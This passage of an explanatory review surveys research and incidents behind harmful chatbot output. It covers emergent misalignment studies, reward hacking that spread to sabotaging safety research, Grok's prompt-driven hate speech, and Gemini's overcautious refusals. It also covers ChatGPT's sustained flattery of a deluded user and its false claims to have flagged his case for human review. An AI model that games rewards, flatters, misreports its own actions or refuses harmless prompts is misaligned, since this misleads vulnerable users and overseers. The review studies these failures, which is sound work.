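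Li, Dai and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, the instructed ones showed no relation between distance and harm. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, the result did not hold for one of the four models, Olmo, in which the relation was as strong with the instruction as with fine-tuning. An instruction may also be a poor imitation of what fine-tuning does, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a simple persona account than against other versions of it.

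Closeness explains where the harm appears but not why it spreads so far. One proposed explanation is that a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model that gives reckless advice only about money has to learn both the bad behaviour and its boundary, while a model that gives bad advice about everything can ignore the boundary. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

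Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by repeatedly training one model on risky financial advice, using different learning rate schedules. They hoped to find a run that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other questions. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more answers, and no run stood out. This fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, though this test covered only one model and one kind of data.

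Another of their results is hard to explain with the persona account. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum, using either the answer with the most votes or the most unpopular one. The unpopular answers caused more broad misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too. Popular answers on a chemistry forum seem unlikely to suggest a malicious writer. Training on them may instead have undone some of the models' earlier safety training, as any further training can.

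Schreiber and Goldstein emphasize overtraining. They saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the coding task. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came after only 8 of the 40 steps, and most of the harm appeared during the remaining 32, when the model had little left to learn about insecure code.

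If this is right, emergent misalignment results largely from training for too long. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a few hostile answers among 720 completions could go unnoticed. Betley's team tracked a model through training and doubted that stopping early would help, because misalignment and skill at the task both kept rising. With medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein themselves found no copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and stayed aligned on their sentences. Zhang's team reports that misalignment usually rises steadily as the loss falls, which also makes it less likely that a model can learn the task without becoming harmful.

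Several of these accounts could be true at once. A model might learn a general solution because it is easier, express it through features that resemble a persona, apply it mostly to nearby questions, and do so more strongly the longer it trains. Researchers disagree about whether one common pattern inside the models accounts for most cases. Li and Dai's team found that the direction associated with misalignment was very similar for models trained on medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but unrelated for models trained on medical advice and insecure code, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. These results are difficult to explain if there is only one pattern.

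### EMERGE and lost capability

A model damaged by fine-tuning can look malicious. If it forgets facts or can no longer keep track of what was asked, it may give dangerous advice through incompetence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called EMERGE to distinguish incompetence from malice.

The EMERGE benchmark has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It tests each model on the same items before and after fine-tuning, leaving out any that concern the subject of the training. Nearly every fine-tuned model has a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers and separately tests science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.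 If a model loses more than five percentage points on these separate tests while becoming more misaligned, the researchers mark the result as doubtful.

The score for each behaviour is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards gets a score of 0.425, because the rate rose 17 percentage points out of a possible 40. The same rise from 10% would give a score of only 0.19.

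The researchers applied EMERGE to eight models that anyone can download, each trained on 13 datasets. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its answers that seem malicious may result from that loss. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much, 5.9 points, with a shift of only 0.217, and the other six models lost little or nothing. The counterpart models trained on good answers hardly changed. Lost capability therefore cannot explain most of the effect, although it could account for some wrong answers in the hallucination tests, where ignorance and bad intent look the same.

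The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model's safety. The researchers trained small add-on components instead of all the weights, and in this model the add-ons do not reach some of the layers' most important parts.

EMERGE also shows that a single rate can miss changes in other behaviours. Training on insecure code produced an average of 0% misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions across the eight models, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the effect is rare in downloadable models of this size. But the same models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

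Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its shift, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein reported a correlation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights, well below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect from code.

The benchmark is a limited test of unsolicited harmful output because its prompts aim at particular behaviours, and some request something harmful, such as malware. The comparison with the partner models shows that fine-tuning caused the change, but not how often the fine-tuned models would harm a user who asked an ordinary question. Betley's questions are fewer and less precise, but they come closer to testing that.

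### Learning to cheat

In all these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. A developer could also produce the effect by accident, through reinforcement learning. Models often learn programming by writing code, with a reward that depends only on whether the code passes automatic tests. A model may then find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Training reinforces this just as it would a correct solution.

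In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing those tasks. Although it had not been trained to do so, it expressed harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

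The researchers then applied ordinary conversational safety training. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. The harm spread much less if the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable. This resembles Betley's result with insecure code for teaching: in both experiments, the same behaviour did less damage when the context made it legitimate. This pattern is some of the best evidence that a model learns from what its training seems to imply about its character, as well as from the behaviour itself.

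Many of the tests gave the model a goal, an opportunity or a malicious partner, so they are only indirect evidence about how it responds to neutral prompts. Training a model to cheat also doesn't always lead to broader misbehavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a separate study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on harmless examples of cheating caused emergent misalignment. However, Taylor's team found the effect weak or absent in two smaller models.

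### A shared mechanism for harmful responses

If harmful behaviour spreads so easily from one subject to another, different kinds of harm may depend on the same parts of a model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by deleting weights. For each weight w, they calculated

importance = w × slope of the loss on harmful answers.

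This estimates how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the importance is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers deleted the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

The researchers needed to delete only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful material, even when the researchers used tricks to get round their refusals, and kept most of their other abilities. Weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

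However, the prompts in those experiments requested harmful content. The results show how a model complies with misuse, but they cannot show that the same model produces insults nobody asked for.

The last part of the study is more relevant because it tested emergent misalignment with open-ended questions. The researchers located the weights that supported misaligned answers, deleted them from the original model, and then trained it on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. The models still learned to give the bad advice but were misaligned on other subjects less often. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the spread of misalignment from training on another. Deleting random weights, or weights that supported compliance with harmful requests, did not reduce the spread.

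So the tendency to comply with a harmful request and the tendency to volunteer harm appear to depend on different weights, which agrees with Betley's finding that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. A developer who removes one tendency should therefore not expect the other to disappear.

The evidence that different kinds of training share a mechanism is less complete. Orgad and colleagues used three subjects, all of them forms of advice, and Li and Dai's team also found that these kinds of data have similar effects inside a model. Insecure code did not fit this pattern in Li and Dai's work, and Orgad's team did not include it in this test. Deleting the weights identified using medical advice and then training the model on insecure code would show whether the shared mechanism extends beyond advice.

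## What can go wrong in the software and instructions around a model?

A model can also start producing harmful output when its weights have not changed. People use it through a product, in which other software writes part of the model's input, runs the model, checks its output, and displays it or reads it aloud. A fault in any of this software can reach a very large number of users within minutes.

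### The path of a request

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot with a search tool why the cheese keeps sliding off her pizza.

1. The software puts the system prompt, any earlier messages and her question into one long text. Faulty instructions entered at this step in both of the Grok incidents described below.
2. A search tool adds passages from web pages that seem relevant. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews picked up jokes this way.
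3. The software sends the whole text to a server, where the model scores the possible next tokens. In August 2025, Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong servers.
4. Sampling software draws a token, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reply is complete. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had bugs here.
5. A filter checks the reply and may replace it with a refusal or the number of a crisis line.
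6. The app displays the reply, or a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In November 2026, a soft toy voiced a refusal about killing, though nobody has established which step failed.

Markers in the text usually separate the operator's instructions from the user's words and any passages from the web. But the model processes all of it together, so a line in the system prompt or a joke on a web page can change the reply as much as anything the user typed.

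### Bugs in running a model

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer questions with what Gizmodo called gibberish. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an "optimization to the user experience". Language models handle tokens as numbers, and the software was choosing slightly wrong ones. If "jelly" were number 5,012 in the vocabulary and "treaty" number 5,013, an error of one would replace "jelly" with "treaty". The numbers were wrong because the inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in certain chip configurations. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after OpenAI announced that it was investigating.

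Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Main period | Extent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Poorer answers |
| A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unlikely tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to three models | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
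| The most likely token sometimes disappeared | Late August to 4 September | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | Poorer answers |

The missing-token bug arose in the sampling step. Anthropic keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the peanut butter example at a temperature of 1, "jelly" (90%), "banana" (7%) and "honey" (2.9%) together pass 0.99, so the software discards "shoelace". If a bug also removes "jelly", the software draws from the other two, and the chance of "banana" rises from 7% to about 71%.

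In December 2024, Anthropic saw likely tokens disappear and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

Neither company reported threats, slurs or dangerous advice from these bugs. Random errors rarely produce a threat, because a threat needs particular words in the right order. The message to Reddy was fluent and kept to the theme of his homework, so a bug that scatters random tokens probably didn't cause it. A missing token could do more harm, because the rest of the reply can stay fluent. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model gives "No" a probability of 95%, "Yes" 4% and other words 1%. If a bug removes "No", the probability of "Yes"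 rises to 80%, and the model may well go on to justify that answer. However, Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The bugs are better evidence that such faults are hard to find. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. The missing-token bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. If someone reran a harmful conversation after a bug like this had disappeared, the model would behave normally, and they might suspect the user of provoking the reply.

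### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Faulty instructions lead more directly to harmful content, because the model is working normally and produces fluent text. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to public posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions.

Grok's replies about South Africa are a clear case of unsolicited output, because the prompts were neutral. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast's account that asked for a player's statistics and got a reply about South Africa. Another user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long answer about alleged racial killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users pointed out that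 a reply was off-topic, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies, according to the statement in Gizmodo, which noted that it was still a mystery who had made it. xAI added that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

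The software adds the system prompt to every request, which explains how an instruction about one political topic could affect answers about dogs and baseball. When asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI", according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own faults is usually poor evidence, as with Gemini's "temporary glitch". Grok's account is slightly better evidence because the system prompt is part of the text from which the model computes its reply, and xAI confirmed that an instruction existed. Grok may still have repeated the wording inaccurately.

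On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, suggesting that political motives might have influenced it. The Decoder suspects that this was a side effect of the same modified prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". That would be a good example of an instruction affecting a subject its writer had not considered. However, the evidence for the wording is Grok's own account, and xAI did not say whether the two events were connected. Within a week, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

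Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check only one possible cause. In February 2025, xAI admitted that someone had changed the prompt to stop Grok from naming Elon Musk, the company's owner, and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the change. The Decoder reports that Grok still gave softened answers to the same questions in April, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. xAI may have been using other controls, such as fine-tuning, which a published prompt would not reveal.

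### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to software that feeds into Grok had brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

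xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. This is the counterfactual test applied to the system prompt. The company blamed three lines:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
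- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, these lines made Grok set aside its core values in some cases to give an engaging reply, and reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, even though none of them was an instruction to express hatred. If one person posts a slur about a news story and another asks Grok underneath whether the story is true, the instruction to reflect the tone makes Grok more likely to reply with another slur, although the person asking wanted only a fact.

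Musk gave a different emphasis on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. Some users probably did try to provoke it, but manipulation can explain at most some of the replies. Engadget reports that Nazi references appeared without prompting in some cases, and xAI's own explanation concerns earlier posts in a thread, which the person addressing Grok may not have written. xAI's explanation doesn't include a count of manipulated replies, which would require comparing each reply with the request and the thread above it.

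xAI and Musk also gave different accounts of the model's role. xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. But on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) reports. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that developers first train such models on unfiltered online data, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. On this view, both accounts can be right, because the model learned the antisemitism in pretraining and the instructions made it much more likely to appear. Removing the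 three lines would then stop most of the posts, but the model would keep what it had learned.

xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The safeguards it had promised in May were a poor match for this fault in any case. They were supposed to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission, whereas in July the instructions came in with a software update.

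### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

An attempt to prevent one harm can cause another. In February 2024, Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. According to MobileSyrup (2024), users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received a racially diverse group, and requests for the Founding Fathers of the United States had produced people who were not white. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Musk, called the company "woke".

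Google was trying to correct the bias described earlier, in which a neutral prompt yields people of only one kind. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as "someone walking a dog". Raghavan gives two reasons for the failure. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, and over time the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

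A correction that applies whenever a prompt omits skin colour will make mistakes when the context implies it. It would correctly leave a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" unchanged, because the wording states the person's colour. But it would wrongly alter a prompt for German soldiers in 1943, where the date and country make the soldiers' colour nearly certain. The instruction to avoid bias that Sun and colleagues gave Sora failed in much the same way.

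Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model's weights or the instructions around it, so it is unclear where this fault arose. Balestri's 2026 audit found no Black or Asian people in the pictures from a later Gemini model, so the correction did not last in a recognisable form.

### Jokes and unsafe advice in AI Overviews

When a product retrieves web pages, the model can repeat harmful content that was not in its training data. Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. After a week in which people shared odd and wrong overviews on social media, Google published a post titled *AI Overviews*. The post says that the feature generally does not hallucinate as chatbots do, because it relies on search results, and that its errors usually come from misreading a question or the language of a page, or from a lack of good information.

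The advice to eat rocks came from a lack of information. Hardly anyone had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and very few pages dealt with the question. One of them was a satirical article, apparently from *The Onion*, that a geological software company had republished on its website. The overview linked to the page and the model summarised it as it should, but did not recognise that it was satire.

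The pizza advice came from a discussion forum. According to Fortune (2024), the overview recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" so that the cheese would stick, and the glue suggestion was still appearing in June. Unlike the question about rocks, the question about cheese is one a cook might well ask. The overview only repeated the forum post, so it added no harm relative to that post. But the cook never saw the forum and had no reason to suspect a joke, so for unsolicited output the relevant comparison is with the cook's question, and by that comparison all of the harm is new.

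Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on advice from forums. It also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This rate is low, but Google does not say whether the glue answer counted as a violation, and a count of unique queries does not show how many people saw each bad answer.

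Later complaints concern answers that sound reasonable. In January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, *The Guardian* showed overviews on medical questions to charities and health experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind called some answers about psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous advice". The same search could also give different answers at different times, drawn from different sources.

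Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources, and that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. *The Guardian* chose its examples and did not measure an error rate, so its findings don't contradict Google's claim about overall accuracy. But an overview can link to a reputable source and still misreport it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and found that health and wellness websites were the most common type of source, so filtering out jokes will not prevent many errors on such subjects.

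*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of overviews on all kinds of subjects. About one claim in nine was not supported by its cited source. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the figure is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 statement that overviews "only show information that is backed up by top web results". If an overview contained five claims, each with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one was unsupported would be 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%.

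Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), so even a small share of dangerous health answers could affect many patients. The number harmed is unknown. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when such advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's own platform, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

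### A soft toy's refusal

A safety message can itself be harmful if a product delivers it at the wrong moment. *AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026) describes My Baby Bunny, a talking soft toy that one product listing recommends for children aged three and over. In a test for the BBC, the journalist Nicola Bryan asked it how babies are made and what a sperm is, and it gave short factual answers. When she asked how the sperm meets the egg, it refused to give "explicit sexual details". She then asked what "sexual" meant, and it replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It also advised her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

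Bryan was deliberately asking sensitive questions, but nothing she said concerned death or self-harm. The reply reads like a refusal mixed with a message for someone in crisis. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* infers that a safety system misinterpreted the conversation, and adds that the toy apologised when Bryan pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* says that the toy apparently misheard the question. If its speech recogniser transcribed "sexual" as "suicidal", for example, a crisis message would be a sensible response to the transcript.

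Nobody has confirmed either explanation. The toy's internal transcript would show what it heard, but NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested* notes that the BBC could not trace the manufacturer, so there is no official account of the cause. It is also unclear whether the model wrote the words or a filter inserted them. Other toys have failed only after long play, which is a separate problem.

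The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a milder case that researchers observed, which illustrates the last step on the path. When a five-year-old told a toy "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". An adult reading that on a screen would recognise a standard notice and ignore it, but a small child hears it in the voice of a favourite toy.

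## Why do long conversations turn harmful?

A chatbot can give sensible replies for weeks and then start giving harmful ones, even though nobody has changed its weights or system prompt. This can happen because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If one of those endorsed a doubtful belief, the next reply is based partly on that endorsement.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

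Suppose a user discusses an odd theory about physics with a chatbot. Each reply has a 5% chance of endorsing the theory until one does, and a 60% chance after that. The table compares this chatbot with one whose chance stays at 5%. All the figures are invented.

| Replies in the conversation | Expected endorsements, chance stays at 5% | Expected endorsements, chance rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
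| 20 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 49 |

A tester who stops after five replies would hardly notice a difference between the two chatbots, but after 100 the second has endorsed the theory about ten times as often. Length does harm in this example only by allowing more chances for a first endorsement and more replies after it. A real user would probably add to the effect, because someone who has just read praise of his theory tends to write about it with more confidence, and the model's next reply builds on that message too.

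Long use can cause harm in two other ways. Some products have a memory that saves details from one chat and adds them to later ones, so a false belief can return in a new chat. Safety instructions can also lose their influence as a chat grows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models departed from a character set by the system prompt within a few turns because their attention to the prompt weakened. A 500-token system prompt is half of a 1,000-token text but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in longer chats, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

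An investigator with the full records could partly separate these causes by sending the same last message in the original chat, in a new chat with memory, and in a new chat without memory. If only the original chat produces harmful output, memory is not the explanation. Repeating the safety instructions just before the last message would then help show whether they had lost their influence.

### Bing and the talking toys

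The problem became widely known in February 2023, when Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers. In one widely shared exchange, a user asked when he could see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and accused him of being a bad user when he corrected it. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had been probing for a darker side to the chatbot, but he had not asked for advice about his marriage.

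Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or reply in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per session and 50 a day, and it began to relax the limits within days. The session limit cleared the conversation before one bad reply could lead to many more, but it did not fix the model, and it also ended long conversations that were harmless.

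In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, described a similar weakness in toys. Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, became less careful as conversations went on. It told testers where to find knives and how to light matches. When they raised a sexual subject, it introduced new ones in growing detail. The testers were looking for faults and used words that a small child would be unlikely to use, but they had not asked for the subjects the bear added. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the toy.

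### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. ChatGPT had encouraged these beliefs for around three weeks. Nolan reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Google's Gemini helped him let go of the beliefs. It may have been able to help because it was not continuing the earlier conversation, but it is also a different model, so this case can't show which difference mattered.

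Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the transcript with Brooks's permission. It has more than a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that ChatGPT treated supposed signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he could not die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws.

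Adler also ran a sample of 200 messages from the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on users' emotional well-being. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Without the same figures for ordinary chats, it is hard to say how unusual this was. The results show that the flattery was nearly constant and that OpenAI had a tool that could detect it, though the company had not committed to using the classifiers in practice.

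When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat. ChatGPT repeated the claims so insistently that Adler, who had worked at the company for four years, began to wonder whether it had gained the ability. These hallucinations were harmful because a distressed person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

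Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next gave general advice about hallucination. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### The Michael Lines lawsuit

Brooks's beliefs seem to have begun with the chatbot, but Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, was already ill. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 July 2026, and the following account rests on the allegations in their *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Lines began using ChatGPT in August 2023 for things like meal plans and powerlifting. He was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and told the chatbot about it. In February 2025, he had a manic episode on a flight, which had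 to divert to Denver.

On 1 March, he wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really believe it, and that he felt completely lost. GPT-4o suggested that he might have a spiritual calling. When he said he was worried that this was a delusion, GPT-4o answered that doubt was part of "confirming what is real".

In another exchange, Lines mentioned that American Express had recorded his call. GPT-4o correctly replied that financial companies do this routinely. But it then asked whether institutions might be reacting to "something divine within you" and told him to watch for patterns. Lines had introduced this belief about himself, and watching for patterns gave him a way to find new evidence for it in everyday events.

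According to the complaint, GPT-4o later spoke to Lines as God. When he wrote that he wanted to "come home", it replied, "Then come." He attempted suicide and survived. Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* reports that days later, while he was still in hospital, GPT-4o asked whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time". Lines needed six months before he was ready to look at the logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

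OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filing. It had not answered the specific allegations by mid-September 2026. His lawyers chose the quotations, and only the full logs would show how often the chatbot also urged him to get help.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 cannot explain the worst exchanges, which Brinsa points out took place that March. An earlier version of the model must have produced them. Memory's role is less clear. The complaint alleges that OpenAI stored what Lines disclosed and built a "psychiatric profile" to keep him talking. But if the harmful replies came in a few very long chats, the earlier turns could account for them without any stored profile.

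### Drift from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, looked for a change inside the model that might explain such conversations. Even after fine-tuning, a model can write as many characters other than the helpful assistant. The researchers had three models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and also as their usual selves. For each role, they averaged the lists of numbers inside the model as it answered. They then computed

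assistant axis = average list as the assistant − average list over the roles.

A reply's position on this axis is the dot product of its list of numbers with the axis, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it writes as the assistant.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

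In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question. The correlations were moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the test covered only harm that a user requested. The role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

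Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. However, the user's latest message is partly a response to the model's earlier replies, so those replies can still reinforce the drift by influencing what the user writes.

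The researchers also tested whether the drift causes harm. They replayed several harmful conversations with the same user messages, but whenever the model's position fell below a typical value for the assistant, their software raised it to that value. In one original conversation, Qwen 3 32B told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality." In the replay, it encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama 3.3 70B originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but in the replay it recognised signs of serious distress. This is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harmful replies, although it comes from a few chosen examples.

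Anyone can download the three models, which also included Gemma 2 27B, and none was among the most capable. The measurement requires access to a model's internal numbers. A company could make it on its own chatbot, but outsiders cannot, so the study does not establish how far ChatGPT or Claude drifts.

### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, tried to predict when a model's output will turn from good to bad. Their study appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, an earlier version, give the formula

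N = Σ (P·B − P·D) × exp(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B/T)],

where the dots are dot products and the sum runs over the items P in the conversation so far. B is the average list of numbers for a set of good answers, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for a set of bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat". T is a constant set by the model's design. N, rounded up, is the number of good statements the model will produce before the first bad one, and a negative result counts as zero.

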